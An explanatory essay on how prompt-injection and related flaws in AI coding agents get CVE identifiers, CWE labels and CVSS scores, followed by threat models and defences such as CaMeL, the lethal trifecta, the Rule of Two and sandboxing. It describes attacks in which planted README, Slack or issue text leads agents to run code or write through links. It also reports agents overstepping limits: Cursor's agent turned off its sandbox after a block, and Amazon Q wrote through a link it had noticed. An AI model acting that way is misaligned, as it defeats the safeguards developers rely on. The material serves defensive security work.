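GhostApproval affected six coding agents that all mishandled symbolic links. CVE rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality or specification. Each vulnerable implementation must get its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification; otherwise, all of them must share one. An agent can use symbolic links securely by checking where they lead, so separate IDs for Amazon and Cursor make sense.

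The same rule has an odd result if we treat the model itself as the vulnerability. If developers can build a secure agent around a model that attackers can mislead, for instance with approval prompts and a sandbox, the fault belongs to each agent that lacks those protections. Vendors already treat most of these cases that way. If developers can't build such an agent, the rule seems to call for a single ID for every product that uses the model, and that record would give developers no safe version to install.

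Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign separate IDs to flaws in one product that the vendor can fix independently, and a single ID if they are unsure whether the flaws are independent. Cursor nevertheless used two IDs in 2025 for what seems to have been one missing check. When a fix is incomplete, a CNA may assign a new ID or reuse the old one. The number of IDs a product has is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes its developers made.

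Plugin4Shell, a flaw in the way coding agents install plugins, raises the same questions without prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, the security company AIR found it in May 2026 in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four let a developer pin a plugin to one exact version that somebody has reviewed. The agents requested that version but didn't check that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so the substituted code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

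This works without a model processing any text. Pinning is an explicit security policy that the agents failed to enforce, and a vendor can test the fix by checking which version the agent fetches. Anthropic patched Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI patched Codex in 0.146.0. When Help Net Security reported on the flaw, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it.

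The article mentions no CVE IDs, but the rules support assigning them to all four products. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. If a product no longer receives fixes, they should still assign one and add a tag that warns users about this. Each agent would probably need its own ID, because each could have checked the version it received.

### When the vendor refuses an ID

If a vendor with the right of first refusal declines to assign a CVE ID, its decision isn't always final, and what happens next depends on whether the flaw is public.

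If the flaw is public and the CNA declines to assign an ID or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide for itself whether there is a vulnerability and, if there is, direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the first refusal. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA says there is no vulnerability, the person who reported it must use the CVE Program's dispute process.

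A researcher whose report was rejected may therefore get a CVE ID faster by publishing the flaw, which is an awkward incentive when the flaw has no fix. GhostApproval has been public since July, so someone could still request an ID for Claude Code under this rule despite Anthropic's refusal, and a Root might disagree with Anthropic.

Vendors sometimes lose such disputes. The CVE Board (2026), which governs the program, describes one in the minutes of a January meeting, without naming the companies. A vendor did not at first consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but another CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. It is unclear from the minutes whether AI was involved.

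At the same meeting, the CVE Board said that the 72-hour limit begins only once someone has determined that there is a vulnerability. This appears to conflict with the published rule, which starts the Root's 72 hours when the Root learns of the refusal. In practice, a researcher may wait much longer than three days while the organisations argue about whether the flaw is a vulnerability. Board members agreed that clearer records of how CNAs reach these decisions would prevent some misunderstandings.

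A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an ID anyway, so that people have a name for the "vulnerability-like" issue. This rule is of limited help here because it applies when the CNA is in doubt, and vendors that rejected the reports described earlier generally sounded certain.

Assigning IDs generously also has a drawback, because each new ID can mean work for every company that uses the product. At a July forum on AI and vulnerability reports, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that they were receiving far more reports than before, including many that ignored a product's trust or threat model. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the forum that CVE is a naming system and that a growing list doesn't by itself mean greater danger.

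If the purpose of CVE identifiers is to name flaws, GhostApproval in Claude Code is a good candidate for one. Callahan's article gave it the identifier of a different Claude Code flaw, a mistake that would have been less likely if GhostApproval had its own.

### Applications, models and an unfinished playbook

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE ID should normally go to the software around a model. It compares the model to the database in an SQL injection attack. The database runs the query as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let an attacker write part of it. Similarly, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is doing what its training makes it do, and the application should have limited who could reach the model or what its output could cause.

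NVIDIA would give a model a CVE ID only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem is specific enough to that model that an ID would help users find and fix it. It thinks models almost never meet either condition. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training to add a hidden behaviour, because users could then identify the bad copy and replace it.

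Friendly Fire supports NVIDIA's answer to the second question, because the same text worked on four models from two companies. An ID for one of them would have wrongly suggested that the other three were safe. The vendors' practice is also consistent with NVIDIA's answer, since all the CVE IDs discussed so far belong to editors, agents or other software rather than models.

The database comparison is less convincing. A developer can stop SQL injection by sending the query and the stranger's data to the database separately, but models offer no equally reliable separation. Gray Swan's tests showed that models differ greatly in how well they resist injection, so users of a weaker model could reduce their risk by switching. A CVE ID might help them, but somebody would first have to decide how much resistance is enough, and no CVE rule sets that standard.

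Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE ID solely on the basis that a product uses AI. A vendor that rejected every report involving a language model would break this rule. NVIDIA bases its position on where the weakness is and whether an ID would help, which is compatible with the rule.

The CVE Program's AI working group tried to write more specific guidance. April 2025 notes from the CVE Program (2025) mention a plan to review the first draft of an AI playbook on 12 May and a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records. The draft was delayed, and later minutes of the CVE Board (2025) give 7 July as its expected date.

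The group presented a draft to the CVE Board (2025) on 1 October. The draft covered prompt injection, among other issues, and was meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE IDs. Like NVIDIA, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. The Board discussed whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post, and asked for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

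The group does not appear to have published a final version. The August 2026 rules don't list the playbook among the documents that CNAs might need to consult, or describe a tag for AI. So CNAs still have to work out for themselves how general rules apply to an agent misled by prompt injection.

Microsoft's own severity table for AI systems lists prompt injection as a type of vulnerability. The table defines it as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output with a "specific security impact", and the rating depends on that impact. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it requires no action from the victim and Important if it does.

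This differs from Microsoft's decision to treat prompt injection in Copilot as only the route to a vulnerability, but both approaches require the attacker to achieve something beyond misleading the model. Tenable's file-name attack could therefore count as prompt injection and still not qualify as a vulnerability. The table also excludes a common result of prompt injection, the extraction of a service's system prompt (the hidden instructions from its developer), which Microsoft doesn't treat as a vulnerability.

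Other CNAs disagree about that, so the same behaviour can get a CVE ID in one company's product and not be treated as a vulnerability in another's. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck published an ID for a flaw that let users of OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, read its assistant's system prompt. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, gives the flaw a score of 5.3 under CVSS version 4.0.

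### CWE-1427 and indirect prompt injection

A CVE record must also name the type or cause of the flaw, and the CVE Program recommends using CWE for this. The type closest to prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November.

One of MITRE's examples is a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The program inserts whatever the user types into a prompt, so the user can add an instruction to write a poem in the style of a pirate. The developer can fix this by accepting only text in the form of a CWE number.

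The fix works because the program has an exact rule for valid input. A coding agent has no such rule for a README, which can contain almost anything, including instructions the agent needs. MITRE rates the effectiveness of removing misleading input as high, which seems right for the chatbot but much too optimistic for the recipe website.

According to a note in the entry, this type should be used only if the weakness lies in how the product builds the prompt. A different type might be needed if the main concern is, for example, "generating prompts from third-party sources that should not have been trusted", which MITRE illustrates with indirect prompt injection. Most attacks on coding agents fit that description, so the weakness type most people would associate with them may be the wrong label.

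MITRE doesn't forbid the label, and CNAs use it for indirect injection anyway. One record listed by GCVE concerns Theia, a platform for building code editors, which automatically loaded prompt files from untrusted projects. Those files could replace the AI's system instructions. The record lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers the use of functionality from an untrusted source. Using both seems sensible, because CWE-829 identifies the decision that Theia's developers could most easily change.

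### What the labels do to counts

GCVE's *CWE-1427* page listed 19 vulnerabilities of this type in mid-October 2026. By mid-November, the page at CIRCL listed 29, while vuln.today's *CWE-1427* page listed 17 that month. New records explain part of the difference, but the databases evidently don't hold identical data.

All three counts leave out the best-known case, the Copilot flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) shows that Microsoft filed it under CWE-77, command injection. This is defensible, since CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, and MITRE had added an example of prompt injection to CWE-77 before CWE-1427 existed. But CWE-77 also covers conventional attacks in which a program passes untrusted text straight to a command line, so a search for it returns the Copilot flaw among many records unrelated to language models.

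The record's description mentions command injection in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, but not prompts, models or approval settings. Other flaws that attackers reached through prompt injection are labeled as path traversal or as a gap between a check and an action.

Amazon labelled a very similar flaw differently. In CVE-2026-78379, listed by GCVE, a crafted prompt could switch off the human consent step in Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, and then run code on the agent's machine. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5 and filed it under CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection, although the fault was in the code that let the model turn off the consent step. Microsoft's and Amazon's agents could both bypass their own approval steps, but only Amazon's flaw appears in a count of prompt injection flaws.

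Counts can also be too high. The vuln.today list includes a flaw in Johnson Controls building-automation software that lets an attacker who already has high privileges make a program load the wrong file. Nothing in the description involves a language model, so the label is probably a mistake. The list has only 17 records, so one such error is about 6% of the total.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of language-model agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, and found that about 1.57% were relevant to AI. About 1.05% of all records were traditional vulnerabilities in the software supply chain for AI, and about 0.52% involved attacks on AI itself, such as misleading a model.

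These shares correspond to roughly 1,340 and 670 records. The second figure is far larger than any count for CWE-1427, but the two are not directly comparable because Maugeri's category includes other attacks on AI and many of the records are older than CWE-1427. The study also ended before most of the 2026 cases.

Maugeri's method is limited by what the CNA wrote in the record. A system that reads only the description of CVE-2025-53773 cannot tell that a misled model was involved. Maugeri recommends that future studies include full advisories and other outside sources. That would help with this record, which links to Rehberger's account.

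These figures count how often a CNA chose certain words or a certain label, not how often prompt injection leads to code execution in coding agents. The CVE Program allows a record to list several causes, so Microsoft could have kept command injection and added CWE-1427. But if prompt injection was only the attacker's route to the flaw, listing it as a second cause isn't quite right. At the CVE Program's July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted records to show more clearly how attackers combine weaknesses. A field for this would let people count the route and the faulty check separately.

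### How one answer changes the CVSS score

The Copilot flaw's severity score of 7.8 comes from Microsoft's answers to eight questions. The attack vector (AV) is local, the attack complexity (AC) is low, the attacker needs no prior privileges (PR), and user interaction (UI) is required. The scope is unchanged, so the damage stays within the part of the system governed by the same permissions. A successful attack has a high impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A).

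CVSS version 3.1 gives each answer a number. For a flaw with unchanged scope and at least some impact, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A high impact counts as 0.56 for each of C, I and A:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

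The other values are 0.55 for a local attack, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.62 for required user interaction:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83

The sum is 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8. GCVE lists the two parts as 5.9 and 1.8.

If the scorer decides that the attack works over a network and changes nothing else, the attack vector value rises from 0.55 to 0.85, exploitability rises to 2.84, and the sum of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-62222* shows this combination for a command injection flaw in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code.

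Both flaws let an attacker run code on a developer's machine, but only after the developer does something. Whether the attack counts as local or network depends on how the scorer views the attacker's text. If the text arrives in a downloaded project, it resembles a malicious document that someone opens, which CVSS normally treats as local. If the agent fetches it from a chat service, a network attack seems more natural. In the recipe website example, the planted line would open the calculator from either the README or a Slack message, but moving it to Slack could add a full point to the score.

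The table shows what other answers do. All three flaws require no privileges and have a high impact in every category.

| Flaw | Attack vector | Complexity | User interaction | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Local | Low | Required | 1.83 | 7.8 |
| Copilot Chat, CVE-2025-62222 | Network | Low | Required | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | Network | High | None | 2.22 | 8.1 |

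A flaw that can be exploited over a network with low attack complexity and no user interaction would score 9.8, the figure Ravia gave for the DuneSlide flaws. If a scorer counted the developer's ordinary request to the agent as user interaction, the score would drop to 8.8 and the severity rating from critical to high.

The CVSS formula does not include the probability that the model will follow the injected text. An attack that works once in 100 attempts can receive the same score as one that always works. A scorer could treat the model's unpredictability as high attack complexity, which would lower the Copilot flaw's score from 7.8 to 7.0. But CVSS has only two levels of complexity, so attacks with 1% and 60% success rates could still receive the same score.

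A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In June 2026, GCVE listed an estimate of about 12% for the Copilot flaw that scored 7.8 for severity. In July, STAR Labs listed about 0.7% for the one that scored 8.8. Anyone patching in order of severity would have started with the flaw that attackers were apparently much less likely to exploit.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

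In the European Union, manufacturers may have to report a flaw whether or not it has a CVE ID. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product with digital elements that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" describes rather well an agent that injected text can mislead, and the definition has no exception for imperfect detection. A manufacturer could still argue that the user's choice, not the product, caused the harm.

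The Act's reporting duty, which the EU set to begin on 11 September 2026, covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

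Laboratory demonstrations such as Friendly Fire and GhostApproval don't trigger this duty. The instructions for Codex that Forever Security found on a customer's computer are a harder case. Someone had evidently tried to mislead the agent, but other software blocked the malicious package before Codex could install it.

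## Threat models for coding agents that can be misled

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to think of prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection, the attack it is named after. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous because prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a proper remedy. Anyone who designs a coding agent or runs one on a laptop therefore has to plan for a model that attackers can sometimes mislead.

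### A query with a parameter

SQL is the language in which programs send requests to a database. Suppose the recipe website has a search box that should find only published recipes. The developer might build each query by pasting the visitor's words into a line of SQL:

`SELECT title FROM recipes WHERE published = 1 AND title = 'soup'`

A visitor who types `soup' OR 'a' = 'a` closes the quotation marks early and adds a condition:

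`SELECT title FROM recipes WHERE published = 1 AND title = 'soup' OR 'a' = 'a'`

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every recipe, including unpublished drafts. The developer can prevent this by leaving a gap in the query and sending the visitor's words separately, as a parameter:

`SELECT title FROM recipes WHERE published = 1 AND title = ?`

The database works out the structure of the query without using the parameter, then compares the parameter with the titles. The same visitor now gets no results, because no recipe is called `soup' OR 'a' = 'a`. The protection works for any input, so the developer doesn't have to recognise an attack.

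A model's input doesn't separate instructions from data. If a developer puts a README between markers that label it as data, the model still predicts its next token from the markers and the README together. David C recommends markers because they make attacks harder. But they only make the model more likely to ignore a planted instruction, whereas a database can't execute a query parameter at all.

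David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers should reduce the chance and the impact of an attack, mainly with ordinary software that limits what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory.

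A customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra permission. It then had authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Blocking a list of file names wouldn't have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Cursor had the same problem in 2025, when it protected one set of settings files and soon had to protect others.

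Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for their own file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because they didn't have one.

Programmers could repair the compiler this way because it wrote statistics and debugging output in separate steps, and each step could use a different authority. A coding agent's model doesn't handle the developer's instructions and a stranger's in separate steps, and nothing in the tool calls it writes shows whose text led to them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies of a related problem, that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

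David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who posts a bug report should not be able to run commands on the developer's laptop, so an agent that has read the report should not be able to either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes much the same principle, that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Taken literally, this would stop a coding agent from running the tests after reading a stranger's README. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that a person who made one such proposal admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

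### CaMeL and separation outside the model

Software around the model can restore some of the missing separation by tracking how untrusted data influences trusted actions, even if the model can't. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether such influence is possible.

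CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this with two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the developer of the recipe website asks such a system to install the packages the README lists.

1. A privileged model sees only the developer's request. It writes a short program that reads the README, extracts the package names and installs each package.
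2. The interpreter starts the program. To extract the names, it passes the README to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter tags the names as coming from the README, and tags anything derived from them in the same way.
4. Before installing a package, the interpreter checks the tag against a policy. The policy might allow packages the developer has named, and require approval for names that came from a stranger's file.

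The planted line about the calculator can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the README. In that respect, the README is something like a parameter in an SQL query. The line could still change a package name, which is why the tags and the policy matter.

This protection makes agents much less useful. Maloyan and Namiot cite a figure of 77% for the share of tasks CaMeL completed with provable security in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents. Later tests by other researchers found lower rates. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using two models. It completed 37.5% of the runs with either model when its policies were on, compared with 66.7% and 70.8% when they were off. The sample is small, and the margin of error on the 37.5% is about 27 percentage points.

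*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a similar drop on tasks involving Slack. With policies on, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of 21 tasks, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 17 with policies off. The four models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, so weak models don't explain the result.

In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs when its policies were on. With the policies off, it failed to block the attack in 5 of 622 attacked runs. Fixing the plan in advance therefore provided most of the protection in this benchmark, while the policies caused most of the loss in usefulness. This comparison probably understates how much the policies protect, because an attacker who knew they were off could focus on changing values such as package names.

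CaMeL is also slow. In tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds per task, about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent.

None of these tests involved programming, which is probably harder for CaMeL. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds a description of the output format to every tool. The paper presents this as a modest, one-time job, which may be true for a tool that returns a bank balance. But an agent's response to a failing test depends on the contents of the error message, which a format description can't provide in advance. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads along the way.

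Even perfect tracking can't prevent every attack, because a user may ask the agent to follow instructions that an attacker controls. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on an interpreter with computer-checked security proofs, and attacks on it succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A developer who tells a coding agent to set up a project according to its README gives whoever wrote the README the same kind of control, as in the 0DIN attack.

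### The cases compared

In the coding agents described so far, the same model generally both reads strangers' text and chooses the tool calls, so the developer's safety depends on the checks around the model. The table shows which check failed in the main cases.

| Case | Where the text entered | Authority the agent held | Check that was missing or fooled | What changed | CVE ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
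| Copilot's approval setting | Source file or README | Edit project files without asking | No approval for a setting that turned off approvals | Prompt before sensitive edits | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Copilot's patch tool | GitHub issue | Apply patches to a project | Path check missed the destination of a move | Probably fixed in VS Code 1.109.2 | Probably CVE-2026-21523 |
| CurXecute, Cursor | Slack message | Edit the MCP configuration | Cursor saved the edit before the user answered | Fixed in 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-54135 |
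| MCPoison, Cursor | Shared project file; no model needed | Start approved MCP programs | Approval covered a name, not a command | New approval after any change | CVE-2025-54136 |
| Editor setting that names a program, Cursor | Any outside text | Create new settings files | No approval for new dotfiles | Fixed in 1.3.9 | CVE-2025-54130 |
| GhostApproval, Amazon Q | README and a planted link | Write files with the user's permissions | No check of where the link led | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 | CVE-2026-12958 |
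| GhostApproval, Claude Code | README and a planted link | Write files after approval | Prompt named the link, not its destination | Report refused; newer versions warn | None |
| DuneSlide, Cursor | MCP server or web search | Run commands in a sandbox | Model could widen the sandbox; link check failed | Fixed in 3.0 | CVE-2026-50548 and CVE-2026-50549 |
| Friendly Fire, Claude Code and Codex | README | Run commands with automatic approval | Model misjudged the program, and automatic approval didn't stop it | No specific fix known | None known |
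| 0DIN, Claude Code | Error message and DNS record | Run setup commands | Nothing examined what the script downloaded | No specific fix known | None known |
| Cline's issue workflow | Issue title | Use a terminal on a build server | Any GitHub user could start the agent | Cline removed the workflow | None known |
| Gemini CLI's `--yolo` mode | Issue text | Run a list of permitted commands | Gemini CLI ignored details of the list | Fixed in 0.39.1 | None of its own |

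The injected text reached the agents in many different ways, and blocking them all would leave an agent able to read almost nothing. What the agents could do varied much less. In nearly every case they could write a file, run a command or both, and ordinary software can check these actions.

### A threat model for one laptop

Suppose the developer of the recipe website runs a coding agent on a laptop. The agent can edit files, run commands, search the web and read Slack through an MCP server. The laptop also holds a GitHub token, the key for publishing the website, SSH keys and several unrelated projects. A threat model for this agent should assume that the language model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

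Maloyan and Namiot describe three levels of attacker. The least powerful, a "content injector", can post issues, publish web pages and put text in a repository. More powerful attackers can also publish tools for agents or interfere with network traffic. Content injectors could have carried out most of the attacks in the table, so the laptop's threat model should at least cover them. It could exclude malicious MCP servers that the developer installs, but the DuneSlide case showed that it cannot exclude strangers' messages that arrive through legitimate servers.

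The assets are the credentials, the files outside the project and the website's code, which the developer will publish to visitors. The agent's own settings are also an asset, because an attacker who can change them may be able to reach the others.

Most of the text the model reads should have no authority to instruct it, including READMEs, code comments, file names, error messages, search results, Slack messages and descriptions of MCP tools. The developer's typed request should have that authority, and so should a rules file that the developer wrote or carefully reviewed. Trusting a folder doesn't give the text in it authority, because someone else may have written that text.

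The developer also needs to know where software can stop a bad request. Maloyan and Namiot list four trust boundaries and report that 73% of tested platforms failed to enforce at least one of them. At one of the four, the user's instructions should outrank outside content, but a model that sometimes follows instructions in that content can't be relied on to enforce this. The dependable boundaries on the laptop are between the model and its tools, between those tools and the rest of the machine, between the laptop and the internet, and between the files the agent writes and the programs that later act on them.

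To estimate the consequences, David C recommends imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. With an unrestricted terminal, the attacker could steal every key on the laptop, publish an altered website and add a command that runs each time the developer opens a terminal. If the agent could write only to the project folder and had no keys or internet access, the attacker could damage the recipe website's code but would find it much harder to do anything else. The developer can assess these consequences without knowing how often an injection succeeds.

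### Controls drawn from the cases

The Copilot and CurXecute attacks both worked by changing a file that granted permissions or started a program. The agent's permission settings should be stored where the agent can't change them. Changes to files that can start programs should need approval of the exact command, because MCPoison exploited an approval that covered only a name.

The setting that turns the sandbox off needs the same protection. In an attack on Cursor that Help Net Security describes, a web page hid a command for the agent, and the user approved it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, so the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions might not prevent this, because the agent was trying to complete a task it treated as approved by the user. Cursor fixed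 the flaw on 1 October 2026.

GhostApproval shows why a coding agent should follow any links to find a file's real location before asking for approval. Ordinary code has to do this rather than the model, because the model may notice a link and still write through it. ITPro reports that Amazon Q identified the link in its reasoning during Wiz's tests and wrote through it anyway. The check also has to cover every file the action will change, which Copilot's patch tool failed to do, and the agent should write nothing to disk until the user has answered.

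A list of safe commands has to account for the arguments, folder and configuration that each command will use. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes a flaw in Codex, which allowed the command `git show` because its name suggests that it only displays information. The command can do more with certain arguments, and the attack led to code execution. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0.

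Checking paths and commands wouldn't have stopped Friendly Fire or the 0DIN attack, because in both the agent ran the script it had selected. The operating system can still limit what such a script can reach, using a sandbox that lets it write only to the project, keeps it out of the developer's home folder and blocks internet access except to approved sites. The sandbox would also have to restrict DNS lookups, because the 0DIN script received its command through one. The model must not be able to change these limits, but in DuneSlide it could widen them.

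Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them if the agent runs the wrong program. GitHub's codespace held a token that ahacker1's attack could steal. The recipe website's publishing key should be in a separate system that the developer uses only after reviewing the changes. If an agent needs a key, Willison (2026) suggests one for a non-production account with a strict spending limit. Auto mode did well in tests, but Willison still wants to keep agents away from access that could do harm. A project's test instructions could tell the agent to fetch a malicious package, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent that.

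Controls that seem safe separately can fail in combination. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked agents in three vendors' build pipelines, including Anthropic's. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged explains that one part of a pipeline approved a command because it looked harmless and another published the output by default, so secrets leaked even though neither decision was wrong by itself. Anthropic patched several such routes, and Meged learned from each patch where to look next. A threat model therefore has to trace data from an outsider's text to its final destination.

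### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a short rule meant to make threat modeling easier. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into stealing data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

The rule works well for data theft, provided the developer counts everything that could happen after the agent writes a file, as well as the tools on its list. Suppose the agent on the laptop can read and edit files but has no terminal or web access. It could still send data out by writing a JSON file that makes the editor contact an attacker's server, as in the IDEsaster attacks, or by changing a setting so that the editor starts the attacker's program, which could then use the internet.

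Attackers can also use code execution to do harm without stealing data. To have the recipe website deleted, an attacker only needs to plant an instruction where an agent with terminal access will read it. An agent with no private data or internet access would pass the trifecta test but could still destroy the project.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

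- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion of changing state because it covers attacks that the trifecta misses. Writing a file and running a command both change state, so the rule applies to code execution.

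The agent on the laptop has all three properties when it works on a stranger's project. Meta's own example of a coding agent gives up property A (processing untrusted input). It works inside a company and filters what it reads by author. This filtering wouldn't suit a developer who downloads strangers' code, and it could be difficult for any project that uses outside packages.

Giving up B means running the agent in a sandbox without credentials or private files. Meta says an injection would then have no meaningful impact. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), soon objected that combining untrusted input with the ability to change state can be harmful even without sensitive data. For example, even if the sandbox held only the recipe website's code, an attacker's program could alter that code, and the developer might publish the result. Meta could reply that the code is itself a sensitive system,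 but then every useful coding agent has property B.

For a coding agent, giving up C would mostly mean asking a person to approve each change. GhostApproval shows how this can fail, because the developer can approve one change and get a different one.

The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time, but files remain after a session ends. In the Roo Code attack, the agent could write a file that did nothing until the user reopened the workspace. Each session might satisfy the rule, and the attacker's program would still run. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established principles such as giving a program only the access it needs. For coding agents, it is more useful for identifying risk than for establishing that a setup is safe.

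### Tired approvers and lost usefulness

Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two rely on human approval for difficult cases, but people who see many approval prompts stop reading them. Even the professional testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands, although they knew they were being evaluated. The developer of the recipe website would do better with prompts only when an action would leave the sandbox or start a new program than with one for every edit.

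Automatic filters avoid this problem but can make the agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all the fixed attacks, which had succeeded less than 10% of the time without it. But the model's success rate on ordinary tasks without attacks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

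Open-ended requests add to the risk. In AutoDojo's banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action to the agent. Developers often give coding agents open-ended requests such as "fix the failing test" because they want the agent to work out what to do.

Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. A developer who has to allow another download site several times a day may turn off the network limits altogether.

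### Programs outside the sandbox

An attacker can get out of a sandbox even when it works as designed. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security published seven ways around the limits on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside the sandbox and wrote something in the project that a trusted program outside later ran or relied on.

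One attack on Cursor used a Python virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copy of the program that runs Python code. If the recipe website had one, the attack would go like this:

1. Planted text leads the agent to replace the project's copy of Python with the attacker's program. The sandbox allows this because the file is inside the project.
2. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, looks for copies of Python so that it can offer them to the developer.
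3. The extension runs the copy it finds in the project, which starts the attacker's program with the developer's full permissions.

The agent's command stayed within its limits. Two other attacks on Cursor worked differently. One used Git data stored under an unexpected folder name, and the other used a configuration file for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points as an agent works. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0.0, and the hook flaw is listed as CVE-2026-48124.

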